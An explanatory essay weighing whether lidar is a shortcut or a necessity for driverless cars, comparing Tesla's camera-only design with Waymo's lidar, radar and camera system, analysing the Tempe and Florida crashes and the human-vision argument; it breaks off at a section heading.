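# Is lidar a shortcut or a necessity for self-driving cars?

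## What do lidar and cameras measure, and what is the dispute about?

Lidar (short for "light detection and ranging") is a sensor that measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. Developers of self-driving cars disagree about whether a car needs it. Tesla, Elon Musk's electric-car company, relies on cameras alone and holds that good enough software can work out the rest from their images. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now carries passengers in more than ten cities with nobody at the wheel. It fits its cars with cameras, lidar and radar, and holds that cameras alone will not make a driverless car safe enough. Most other robotaxi developers agree with Waymo.

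Both companies agree on the physics. They disagree about how much software can recover of the information a camera doesn't capture, and about how safe a car must be before its maker removes the human driver.

### What each sensor measures

A lidar fires a very short pulse of infrared light and starts a clock. Some of the light bounces off whatever it hits and returns to a detector, which stops the clock. The distance follows from the travel time:

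*d* = *ct*/2

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and *t* is the time between pulse and echo. The formula divides by two because the light travels out and back. An echo from a wall 100 metres away returns after about 667 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). A timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres, so measuring to within one centimetre requires timing the echo to within about 67 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) credits the company's lidar with millimetre precision, while an earlier Waymo post on its newest sensors describes centimetre-scale accuracy. Both can be true, because precision is how closely repeated measurements agree and accuracy is how close they are to the true value, but neither post gives test data.

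The lidar also records the direction of each pulse, which together with the distance fixes a point in space. Repeating this across the field of view produces a point cloud, the set of 3D points from one sweep. A pedestrian appears as a person-shaped cluster of points at a measured distance, by day or night, because lidar emits its own light. A lidar can also measure how strongly a surface reflects the laser, but it does not record colour, so it cannot distinguish a red traffic light from a green one.

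Waiting for echoes also limits how many points one laser can collect. An echo from 500 metres takes about 3.3 microseconds to return, so a laser that waits for each echo before firing again can measure at most about 300,000 points a second. Manufacturers raise the count by running many lasers side by side, but the result is still sparse compared with a photograph. One frame from Waymo's newest camera has 17 million pixels.

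A camera emits no light of its own. Its lens sorts incoming light by direction, so each pixel records the brightness and colour of the light from one small patch of the view. The image shows fine detail, such as lane markings, brake lights, the lettering on a sign and the way a pedestrian is facing, but it does not record distance. In the simplest model of a camera, a point *X* metres to the side and *Z* metres ahead appears on the image at *x* = *fX*/*Z*, where *f* is the focal length. Doubling both *X* and *Z* leaves *x* unchanged, so an adult 1.8 metres tall at 40 metres fills as many pixels from head to foot as a child 0.9 metres tall at 20 metres. Software has to work out which of the two it is from other clues, a task called depth estimation.

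Radar times echoes as lidar does, but it uses radio waves instead of laser light and also measures speed directly. A wave that bounces off an approaching car comes back at a slightly higher frequency (the Doppler effect). The shift equals 2*vf*/*c*, where *v* is the closing speed, *f* is the radar's frequency and *c* is the speed of light. At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radar, a closing speed of 30 metres per second raises the frequency by about 15 kilohertz. A camera, or a pulsed lidar of the kind described here, has to compare an object's position at two moments to work out its speed. Radar shows less detail, however. Its waves are about four millimetres long, and a beam spreads by an angle of roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. For an antenna ten centimetres wide, that angle is about two degrees, so the beam is about four metres across at a distance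 of 100 metres, and the radar can fail to separate a pedestrian's echo from that of a parked car beside them.

CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) quotes a 2026 talk in which Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said that cameras provide resolution and colour, lidar provides the 3D structure of the surroundings, and radar helps with measuring speed and with bad weather. Lidar and radar are active sensors, meaning they emit their own signal, while cameras are passive and depend on the available light. Each of the three fails in some conditions.

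### From sensor readings to steering

A self-driving car must turn pixels and points into driving decisions, and developers usually split this work into perception, prediction and planning. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist who is nearing a parked van. Perception uses the sensor readings to identify a cyclist 35 metres ahead, moving at five metres per second, and a stationary van beyond. Prediction estimates what will happen over the next few seconds. The cyclist will probably swing left to pass the van but may stop behind it. Planning then picks a path and a speed that leave room for either, and the car's controllers translate the plan into steering and braking.

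Perception has two parts, location and recognition, and the argument over lidar concerns the distinction between them. Location covers where a thing is, how big it is, and how it is moving. Recognition covers what it is and what it is likely to do. Lidar helps mostly with location. It can measure the distance to a van without any software having learned what a van looks like. But the car has to rely mainly on the camera image to tell that a cyclist is glancing over a shoulder and so is about to move left.

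A car with several kinds of sensor also has to combine their readings into one estimate, a process called sensor fusion. According to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026), Waymo processes each sensor's data in a separate system before fusing the results.

Tesla does not separate the stages this way. The historian Andrew Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, describes its software as end-to-end: camera images go into a neural network and driving commands come out. Waymo also trains its networks jointly, Miller writes, but keeps perception and planning distinct so that engineers can tell a misreading of the road from a bad decision. Waymo adds a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. The two companies also disagree about lidar, but that is a separate dispute. Wayve, a British start-up that Miller also discusses, for example, uses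 an end-to-end network and still adds radar to some of its cars.

The dispute also depends on who is responsible for the driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 2 is driver assistance, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates while a human supervises at all times. Level 4 is driverless operation, in which the system does all of the driving within set areas and conditions. No human is responsible for the driving at Level 4, and the car has to reach a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong. If a sensor misses a pedestrian at Level 4, there is no supervising human who might still brake, as there is at Level 2.

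Tesla works at both levels. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) package, which it sells to car owners, is Level 2, and those owners remain legally responsible for the vehicle (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Tesla describes its Robotaxi service as Level 4. Its *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) lists the operating conditions as all public roads, day and night, in light and moderate rain, fog or snow, but excludes heavy rain, flooding and icy roads. Under the plan, a Robotaxi that unexpectedly encounters extreme weather should pull over at the nearest safe place and park.

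### How the two camps formed

Self-driving cars used cameras before lidar. Miller starts with Ernst Dickmanns, a German engineer who in 1994 put an automated driving system into two Mercedes sedans. Each had two pairs of forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto. The cars reached 130 kilometres per hour on European motorways, and in 1995 the team made a 1,600-kilometre trip on open roads in which the car drove itself 95% of the time. To judge distance, the software compared an object's size or position in frames taken at different moments. This took several frames, which was too slow when another car cut in sharply ahead.

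Lidar arrived with a series of contests that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held from 2004. In the first, no vehicle finished the 142-mile desert course, and the best got 7.4 miles. A year later five finished. Stanley, a Volkswagen from Stanford University, won by covering 132 miles in six hours and 54 minutes. It carried five laser scanners on its roof, a colour camera and two radar antennas. Miller attributes the improvement to Stanley's software, which could fuse the sensor data into one consistent model of the terrain, rather than to the sensors themselves, because the best car of 2004 also had cameras, lidar and radar.

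The 2007 contest took place in a mock city with intersections and other traffic. Boss, the winning car from Carnegie Mellon University, carried 11 lidars and four radars as well as cameras. Dolgov, who entered the field through that contest, told the venture capital firm a16z in an interview that the contest's radars, lidars and cameras were "the same stuff we still use today". Google started its project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanley team, and turned it into a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. By then the other developers testing on public roads, among them Cruise, Uber, Argo AI and Aurora, had also settled on lidar, radar and cameras.

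Tesla left this consensus in 2016. Neural networks had become much better at finding cars and people in images since 2012, and Tesla began to build cars with eight cameras and a more powerful computer, betting that vision and computing would eventually be enough. Those cars still had a forward radar and short-range ultrasonic sensors, but no lidar.

Tesla made its case publicly at its Autonomy Day event on April 22, 2019. Musk said that "anyone relying on lidar is doomed". Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, argued that people drive by sight on roads designed for sight. He called lidar a shortcut that gives developers "a false sense of progress".

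Tesla removed radar next, starting in May 2021 with Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America. *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot* (Claims Journal, 2021) reported that Musk had called radar one of the last "crutches" Tesla wanted to be rid of. Tesla dropped radar from the Model S and Model X in February 2022, according to Motor Authority, and announced that October that it would remove ultrasonic sensors too. Tesla therefore rejected lidar several years before it adopted a camera-only design, and it was still selling cars with radar when it made its 2019 statements.

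### The two sensor sets of 2026

The current owner's manual for the Model Y, the car that Tesla's Robotaxi service started with, does not support Miller's claim that Tesla quietly put a radar back in late 2023. In the section on what monitors the surrounding area, Tesla's *Cameras* lists eight cameras and no radar: one camera on the front bumper, one above the rear licence plate, one in each door pillar, two behind the windshield and one on each front fender. The Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without steering wheel or pedals that entered service in Austin, Texas, in September 2026, has the same eight cameras in the same places. It also has a radar, but Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab Roundup*, explains that it is inside the cabin and serves mainly to adjust the airbags to the passenger's size and weight.

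Waymo says its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views all round the car up to 500 metres away. It has fewer than half as many cameras as the previous generation, which Waymo attributes to the 17-megapixel image sensor. Some of the lidars are short-range units, placed so that their distance measurements line up with the camera images of the area close to the car, where a cyclist may be passing or a door may open. Waymo also fits cleaning systems to keep the cameras clear of rain, grime and ice.

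The cars also differ in their use of maps. Waymo drives with detailed maps made in advance, which it treats as one more input alongside the sensors. Before Tesla launched its service, Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla's cars do not require such maps.

| | Tesla Robotaxi (Model Y) | Waymo, sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Exterior cameras | 8 | 13 |
| Lidars | none | 4 |
| Exterior radars | none | 6 |
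| Microphones for sirens | yes | yes |
| Detailed maps made in advance | not required | used as an extra input |

The two fleets differ in so many ways that comparing them does not isolate the effect of lidar. Even without lidar, Waymo's cars would have more cameras, six radars and a map.

### Three meanings of "necessary"

People who call lidar necessary may mean that without it, driverless cars are impossible, cannot be made safe enough, or will arrive later. The two camps do not simply take opposite sides on each of these claims.

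Waymo does not claim that self-driving is impossible without lidar. Dolgov grants that people drive with their eyes, which he calls a "proof of existence", and he considers cameras a reasonable choice for anyone building a driver-assistance product or trying to roughly match a human driver. Tesla denies the claim, and since September 2026 it has been driving paying members of the public around Austin in a car with no lidar or steering wheel.

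Waymo's claim is about safety. In Dolgov's words, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". The rate of serious crashes falls as developers improve the software, whichever sensors the car has. Dolgov claims that with cameras alone, the rate levels off while it is still too high for driverless operation, and that more work of the same kind will not lower it. In August 2026, Waymo wrote more bluntly that cameras "aren't enough" for safe driverless operation at scale.

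That claim depends on what rate is required. Dolgov says it must be "strongly superhuman", and that each added nine of reliability, say from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much work as the one before. Tesla doesn't argue for a lower standard. Musk said in April 2026 that the computer already in its cars, which works only from cameras, is enough to make them much safer than a human driver. Miller thinks citizens should settle the political question of whether robotaxis must be safer than human drivers or only as safe.

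If the claim about delay is right, both lines on the same graph would reach the required rate, but the camera-only line would reach it later. Waymo does not usually argue this in public. The closest example is a Fortune (2025) report that Waymo considers its laser sensors and radars the safest way to run a robotaxi service at scale, "at least for now", which leaves room for cameras to catch up. Tesla asserts the reverse, that a team using lidar will get there later because, as Karpathy argued, lidar lets it put off the recognition problem.

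Waymo makes its own accusation of false progress, but about the route from Level 2 to Level 4, not the choice of sensors. The company wrote in the August post that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit", because a system matures only once it drives with no human in the car to cover for it.

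## What does the shortcut argument claim, and does it hold?

Karpathy made the shortcut argument in the last minutes of his Autonomy Day talk. Most of the talk explained how Tesla trains neural networks to recognise what a camera image contains, and his case against lidar followed from that. It has four steps:

1. A driverless car needs strong visual recognition, because people built roads, signs and signals for human eyes, and because other road users often show by their look or posture what they are about to do.
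2. Lidar points carry too little information for recognition.
3. A team with lidar can still produce an impressive demonstration quickly, because measured distances go a long way in simple traffic.
4. Such a team has made less progress than it thinks, since the recognition problem still lies ahead of it.

In the same talk he argued that cameras can measure distance well enough on their own, citing human drivers and neural networks that had learned to estimate depth. If that is right, lidar is a waste of money. Under the shortcut argument, lidar is also harmful, because it distracts from the problem that must be solved for a car to drive itself.

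### Recognition is necessary

Some of Karpathy's examples were everyday situations. A few lidar points on the road ahead might come from a plastic bag, which a car can drive over, or from a tyre, which it should avoid. He also mentioned a cyclist looking back and a pedestrian absorbed in a phone who may step off the kerb. Other examples came from the long tail, the many situations that are each very rare but together common. Tesla's customers had driven past trucks stacked on trucks, cars lying on their roofs and cars in mid-air.

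When Karpathy joined Tesla, its network detected a car with a bicycle on its rear rack as two objects, a car and a bicycle. Both labels were correct, but the planning software needed to treat the pair as one vehicle because they would move together. Tesla's engineers fixed this by collecting similar images from customers' cars and labelling each one as a single car, whereas a more exact distance to the bicycle would not have helped.

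Lidar users accept the part of the argument that says driving requires vision. Almost everyone in the field agrees on this, according to *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors* (2022) by Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars and worked with Google's project in its early years. Waymo's examples support the point at least as well as Karpathy's. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vehicle on fire on the road ahead. The lanes past it may be physically clear, so the distances alone give the car no reason to stop, yet it ought to turn around or take another route. In its August 2026 post, Waymo added the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision.

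### What a lidar point leaves out

Rough numbers can test the claim that lidar carries too little information. A lidar whose pulses are 0.2 degrees apart in both directions produces points about 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so about four of them land on a tyre lying flat, 65 centimetres wide and 20 high, in one sweep. A camera whose pixels are ten times closer together captures the same tyre in about 400 pixels, each with a colour. Four points are enough to show that something low and solid is lying in the lane, but not whether it is a tyre, a box or a stiff bag. A denser lidar returns more points, and several sweeps add detail, but neither adds colour or lettering.

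Karpathy was right about lidar by itself. But the leading robotaxi developers also used cameras, and a car with both can use lidar to measure the distance to the tyre and cameras to identify it. The bag-or-tyre example counts against a car with no cameras, but it is only weak evidence against adding lidar to a car that has them.

### Substitute or complement

Karpathy's conclusion holds only if lidar is a substitute for recognition. Waymo describes it as a complement, with lidar providing the "wireframe" of the scene and cameras providing the "semantic overlay" that identifies what is in it. Both descriptions can be correct, depending on the task.

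Suppose that to respond well to a hazard, a car must both recognise it and locate it. With cameras alone, the car fails at each task once in 100 times, and the errors are independent, so it mishandles 199 of every 10,000 hazards. Adding a lidar that cuts location errors to one in 10,000 lowers the total to 101, nearly all of them recognition errors. Karpathy is right on this point, since improving the lidar further would barely lower that number. If recognition also improves to one error in 10,000, the car mishandles 101 hazards without the lidar and two with it. The lidar prevents 98 failures when recognition is poor and 99 when it is excellent, so solving recognition does not make the lidar redundant.

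Other jobs need only one of the two. A car can brake for a truck across the lane if either the camera software recognises the truck or the lidar detects something solid there. If each misses one truck in 100, again independently, both miss the same truck only once in 10,000. Out of 10,000 trucks, the camera software alone would miss 100, so adding lidar prevents 99 failures. If the camera software missed only one in 10,000, lidar would prevent less than one failure on average over the same number of trucks. In these jobs, lidar can substitute for recognition, and a team could use it to compensate for weak vision.

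Real errors are rarely independent, so these figures overstate how well the car with two sensors would do. They still show that the need for recognition doesn't make lidar useless. To conclude that lidar is useless, Karpathy must also claim either that cameras will come to locate things as reliably as lidar does, which would remove the location errors without lidar, or that teams with lidar in fact stop working on vision.

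Tesla's own practice in 2019 shows that a ranging sensor can help a company improve its vision system rather than hold that work back. Karpathy said that Tesla used the car's forward radar to label camera images with distances, then trained its vision network on those labels.

### Tempe: measured for five seconds, never recognised

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk at that spot. The car was a modified Volvo with one lidar on its roof, eight radars, 11 cameras and 12 short-range ultrasonic sensors. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct how its software had classified her.

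| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
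| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 110 metres away, travelling at 44 miles per hour. The system then tracked her until the crash without ever labelling her a pedestrian. Every time her label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been. It could not tell from a single position that she was moving, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough to build up a new record, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, but Herzberg was walking across it.

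The software placed Herzberg in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to stop. Uber had capped automatic braking at seven metres per second squared and limited how quickly braking could increase. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 miles per hour needs about 42 metres to stop, and this one had a little over 20. The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. After that, it planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

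The crash supports Karpathy's claim that measurement is not enough. The NTSB's timeline also attributes every label after the first to the lidar, which suggests that Uber was relying on lidar to identify objects, which he said it does badly. But the cameras would not have prevented the crash. In the recording from the driving system's forward camera, Herzberg becomes visible about two seconds before impact, when the car was a little under 40 metres away. It needed about that distance to stop, which left no time to recognise her. Investigators who visited the site at night found that a person could see considerably better there than the video suggests. Lidar and radar gave the software more than three extra seconds, but it failed to use them to avoid her.

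Better recognition was one remedy, but there were others. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's track when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision. If the software had kept the track, the measured positions would have shown something crossing the road at walking pace, whatever its label.

The NTSB named the human operator, rather than sensors or software, as the probable cause. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also faulted Uber's weak safety culture. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving.

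### Florida: the unrecognised trailers

Two fatal crashes in Florida look like the reverse case, in which cars with cameras but no lidar hit something very large that lidar could have measured. On May 7, 2016, near Williston, a 2015 Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 miles per hour on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when a truck turned left across the highway. The car drove under the side of the semitrailer, which tore off the car's roof and killed its driver. It was a clear afternoon, and the NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds.

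On March 1, 2019, seven weeks before Karpathy's talk, a 2018 Model 3 did almost exactly the same thing in Delray Beach. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that the car was travelling at 69 miles per hour and the truck was crossing at about 11. The driver, Jeremy Banner, had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds earlier. It stayed on until the impact and never braked, according to the Florida District Court of Appeal in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (2025).

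| | Tempe, 2018 | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Uber test car (Volvo XC90) | Tesla Model S | Tesla Model 3 |
| Cameras used for driving | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Lidars | 1 | none | none |
| Radars | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Human expected to supervise | yes | yes | yes |

The car that crashed at Williston, Florida, had a forward radar to measure distance, with a range of 525 feet (160 metres) according to Electronic Design. Its records contain no sign that the system ever identified the truck. So the Williston crash, at least, was not a case of recognition without measurement, even if the other Florida crashes are described that way.

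NHTSA (2017), the US road-safety regulator, explained why. The camera's image-processing chip classified vehicles partly by using a large set of pictures of their rear ends, which the side of a trailer did not match. The radar system was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla, not across its path. The car also braked automatically only if both sensors detected an object, including one that the camera could not classify. This was normal at the time. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers and several suppliers, and none said that its emergency braking was designed for crossing traffic.

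A lidar would probably have returned a broad band of points from the side of the trailer, without training on pictures of trailers, if some of its beams had hit above the trailer's lower edge, about a metre off the ground. Whether the car would then have stopped depends on its software, as the Tempe crash had shown.

The Williston crash exposes a weakness in braking only for things the software can recognize, because the car can drive into any object that its training images left out. With a distance measurement, the car can brake for an object it doesn't recognize. Karpathy treats this substitute for recognition as a way of dodging the problem, but it gives the person in the car a second chance when recognition fails.

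The Delray Beach car had eight cameras instead of one, so NHTSA's explanation may not carry over to it. After nearly three years of work on vision, Tesla still had not produced a car that reliably braked for a trailer across its lane. But Tesla sold Autopilot as driver assistance, and it told Banner in an on-screen agreement that the steering feature was for highways without cross-traffic. In both cases the NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the car's driver for relying too much on the automation. It also criticised Tesla for a design that let drivers stop paying attention.

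### Did teams with lidar neglect vision?

The remaining claim in the shortcut argument is that developers who have lidar put off the work on vision and then get stuck. In the talk, Karpathy gave examples of what lidar cannot distinguish, but he gave no evidence about what rival teams had built.

He was probably right that lidar speeds up the early stages. Templeton wrote that lidar, unlike cameras, already detected a large class of obstacles reliably enough to trust with one's life. He reported that most teams saw lidar and radar as the shortest and safest path to a car they could deploy. Those teams would not have objected to the word "shortcut", which is a criticism only if the early progress does not lead to such a car.

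Uber is the best example for Karpathy's side because its labels depended so much on lidar. AutoX, a Chinese company, is an example against it because its vision work came first. Morris reported in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Calls Lidar 'Fool's Errand,' Other Experts Agree* that AutoX had deployed a camera-based system in 2017 and then added lidar for redundancy and extra input.

Waymo matters most here because it has the longest driverless record of any lidar user, and it did not neglect vision. In its early years, one of its separate software modules detected when a traffic light turned green, which takes a camera. Waymo (2024) went further with EMMA, a research model that drives without lidar. EMMA is built on Gemini, Google's multimodal language model. It takes in camera images and text, and it describes the objects it detects and the path it plans in text. Having it reason step by step before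 planning improved the plans by 6.7%. In one test drive shown by Waymo, it yielded to a dog, although nobody had trained it to detect dogs.

Waymo listed EMMA's lack of lidar and radar input among the obstacles to safe driving, along with its inability to handle long stretches of video, and did not present the model as a replacement for its other sensors. In the design Waymo described in December 2025, camera-based recognition is one part of a larger system. One component combines camera, lidar and radar readings for fast reactions. A second, a vision-language model trained using Gemini, uses camera images to handle rare scenes such as the burning vehicle. Both feed a third component, which predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path.

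A slide in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a talk by Waymo's Vincent Vanhoucke, shows that this kind of recognition goes well beyond spotting obstacles. Someone asks a vision-language model whether they may park at a certain spot on a Wednesday at 4 p.m., and it answers that they may, for up to an hour. Lidar alone could not answer that question, however many points it collected. But Waymo also says that such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness to work alone.

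All this comes from Waymo itself, and the most impressive work dates from 2024 or later. Waymo may have been slow to invest in vision around 2019, when Karpathy made his charge, but having lidar did not stop the company from doing the vision work.

The prediction that lidar users would stall has also fared badly. Templeton reported that by late 2022 several of them were running pilots in complex cities with no safety driver. Reliable perception was "not one of the big blockers" for teams that used lidar and maps. The larger task was becoming confident that the car could handle unusual cases, especially ones nobody had seen before.

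That is weaker evidence than it may seem. Templeton was relaying the teams' own view of their remaining challenges, and the unusual cases are where Karpathy expected the recognition problem to show up. A team that counts perception as solved once the car detects every obstacle could still have trouble with an officer's hand signals, and might not classify that as a perception problem. Templeton's report does show that these teams knew about the unusual cases and were working on them, which is hard to reconcile with a false sense of progress.

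Some companies that used lidar did fail. Argo AI closed in 2022, and Cruise later suspended operations, as Fortune noted. Neither event by itself shows that the company had neglected computer vision.

Tesla misjudged its progress without using lidar, so overconfidence in this field has causes other than lidar. In 2019, Tesla expected that its drivers would no longer need to keep their hands on the wheel within about a year, according to Leftlane News' *Tesla*. Miller recounts that its robotaxi pilot began in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars.

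Srikanth Thirumalai, the Waymo executive who wrote the August 2026 post, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that he wanted to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut to safe self-driving. He meant pure end-to-end networks, which Waymo says it tried and found unable to meet its safety standard at its operating scale. Like Karpathy, he was criticizing people who think they have found the faster route.

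By 2022, after leaving Tesla, Karpathy was defending a more modest position. In Templeton's summary of an interview, he said that every extra sensor needs parts, calibration, software and data handling, and that a company should concentrate on vision because it matters most. On this view, lidar distracts a team but does not necessarily mislead it. Jesse Levinson, a co-founder of the robotaxi company Zoox, agreed about the extra work but thought the sensors were worth it. Most other teams accepted that computer vision would probably be good enough some day, and that they might then remove their lidars, as Musk had predicted. They did not know when that would happen, and they wanted cars on the road before then.

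## Does human driving show that cameras are enough?

At Autonomy Day, Karpathy also reminded his listeners that they had driven to the event using vision and a "neural net", the one in their heads. "You were not shooting lasers out of your eyes", Miller quotes him as saying. He argued that a car with good enough cameras and a good enough artificial network should be able to drive too. By 2022, as Templeton reported in *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors*, he was saying that vision is necessary for driving and should also be sufficient.

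Human driving proves that the light reaching a driver carries enough information to drive about as safely as people do. For this to show that cameras are enough for a car without lidar, the cameras must capture as much of that information as eyes do, the computer must use it as well as a brain does, and driving as safely as people do must be good enough.

### What human driving proves

One-eyed drivers strengthen the first part of the argument. The brain judges distance partly by comparing the slightly different views from two eyes. People with one eye lack that cue, yet they can drive. According to *Comparison of visual requirements and regulations for obtaining a driving license*, experiments on real roads did not find that they drove any worse. Some simulator studies did find more crashes among people who had suddenly lost the use of an eye, which suggests that the brain needs time to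 learn to use other cues.

Miller objects that people do not drive by sight alone, since they also hear sirens and feel the tyres lose their grip. That is true, but it is weak support for lidar, because cars can detect these things without it and no human sense works like a laser rangefinder. Tesla's and Waymo's cars both carry microphones, and any car with stability control has sensors that detect a skid.

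The proof from human driving applies only to conditions in which people can drive. In a dust storm too thick for a person to see through, human driving gives no reason to think that a camera would work.

### Does a car camera match the eye?

Sharpness is the easiest property to compare, and it can be measured in pixels per degree of view. Engineers long assumed that the eye could resolve about 60 pixels per degree, which corresponds to 20/20 vision. In *Resolution Limit of the Eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk tested this on 18 people, using a display that slid back and forth to vary the resolution continuously. At the centre of gaze, the limit was 94 pixels per degree for black-and-white patterns, 89 for red-green and 53 for yellow-violet.

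Bosch's *Camera heads* lists a car camera with an image 3,840 pixels wide and a choice of lenses. With the 120-degree lens, the average sharpness is

3,840 pixels / 120 degrees = 32 pixels per degree

The same division for the other lenses gives the figures below. The last column shows how tall a 1.8-metre pedestrian would appear from 100 metres away.

| | Field of view | Pixels per degree | Pedestrian's height in pixels |
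|---|---|---|---|
| Eye, centre of gaze | about 2° | 94 | 97 |
| Eye with 20/40 vision | about 2° | 30 | 31 |
| Bosch camera, narrow lens | 30° | 128 | 132 |
| Bosch camera, wide lens | 120° | 32 | 33 |
| Bosch camera, widest lens | 190° | 20 | 21 |

The wide camera is about a third as sharp as a good eye and just meets the usual eyesight standard for drivers, which is about 20/40 in most places. The narrow camera is sharper than the eye, but only across 30 degrees. Tesla's cameras have fewer pixels, with 5 megapixels in Hardware 4 cars and 1.2 in the older Hardware 3, according to InsideEVs. With a 120-degree lens and the same image shape as Bosch's, they would have about 25 and 12 pixels per degree. A narrower lens would give more.

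More cameras can close the gap in sharpness between a camera and the eye. At the eye's best sharpness, 94 pixels per degree, a full circle is 33,840 pixels around. Nine Bosch cameras in a ring, each covering about 41 degrees, would match that sharpness in every direction at once. A driver can't, because sharp vision covers only about two degrees and drivers have to keep moving their eyes. With nine cameras, the car's computer would have to process 75 million pixels in every frame.

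Sharpness may also matter less than it seems. The review *Visual Impairment and Driving in Older Adults* describes acuity as a poorer predictor of crashes than contrast sensitivity, field of view and visual processing speed. This may be partly because licensing rules keep people with very poor acuity off the road. Still, a camera with fewer than 94 pixels per degree is not necessarily worse for driving than a human eye.

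Dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and darkest things a sensor can record at once, matters in places like the mouth of a tunnel. *X-CAR* (2022), which describes a research vehicle, gives an advertised range of 120 decibels, or a million to one, for a common automotive image sensor. Common estimates for the eye are around 10,000 to one at a glance, and far more once it has had time to adapt. The sensor's advertised range is wider than the eye's at a glance, but the X-CAR team still had problems with dynamic range, among other things, and replaced its cameras after a few years.

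Miller gives the eye the advantage in low light, since it has separate cells for dim conditions. A rough calculation suggests that the advantage depends on the camera's lens. A young person's pupil opens to about seven millimetres in the dark. Bosch's sensor is about eight millimetres wide, so a lens that spreads 120 degrees across it needs a focal length of about four millimetres, and even a bright one (f/1.6) has an opening of only about 2.4 millimetres. The eye collects about eight times as much light from each point in the scene as this lens does, although silicon registers a larger share of the light than the retina does. The 30-degree lens at the same f-number would open to nearly ten millimetres, wider than the pupil. Bosch also offers its sensor with clear filters over half of the pixels, which makes it more sensitive but loses some colour information.

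A driver can lean forward to see past a parked van, or lower the sun visor. A car's cameras cannot move, but its maker can put them in places the driver's head cannot reach. The camera on a Model Y's front bumper, for instance, has a view around the van before the driver does. Cameras also cover every side of the car all the time, while a driver has to look away from the road ahead to check a blind spot.

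Cameras do well on reaction time too. An attentive driver typically takes about a second to start braking for something unexpected, and at 45 miles per hour the car covers 20 metres in that time. A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers ten images in a third of a second. If the software needs all ten to recognise the danger and respond, it still starts braking about 13 metres earlier than the driver would.

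None of these comparisons gives a reason why cameras could not, in principle, match the eye. The cameras on a particular car may still perform worse than the eye, especially wide-angle ones at night.

### Does the computer match the brain?

Templeton replied to Karpathy that computers had nothing like the brain's power to interpret images, so it made sense to give them better senses than a human's. Aircraft designers did not copy birds' flapping wings, he wrote, and engineers usually make up for what a machine lacks by using abilities that animals don't have. He thought it would be quite rare in AI to deliberately restrict a machine to human senses and also hope to match the brain.

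The aircraft analogy shows that a self-driving car need not copy people, but it doesn't show whether copying them would work. Templeton himself expected computer vision to be good enough one day. He made his point about computing power in 2022, and neural networks and chips have improved a great deal since.

Still, Karpathy's example relies on a brain as well as eyes, and estimates of how much computing a brain does differ by several powers of ten. A learner driver also has some 16 years' practice at seeing how people and objects move. The example therefore doesn't show how powerful a computer the car needs or how long its training will take. Tesla has already misjudged the computing power needed once. Miller reports that Musk has acknowledged that Hardware 3 cars may never be able to drive unsupervised, and that Tesla promised free upgrades to customers who had bought the self-driving package.

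Tesla's robotaxis are now better evidence than human driving, because they use the cameras and computers in dispute. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) puts their total at 380,000 driverless miles by August, at low speeds in small areas of Texas. Those miles show that eight cameras and an onboard computer can drive the cars under those conditions, but they are too few to show yet that the cars are as safe as human drivers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues cite an estimate of one police-reported collision per half a million miles of human driving in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, so an average driver would be expected to have less than one collision in 380,000 miles.

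### Dolgov's ladder of nines

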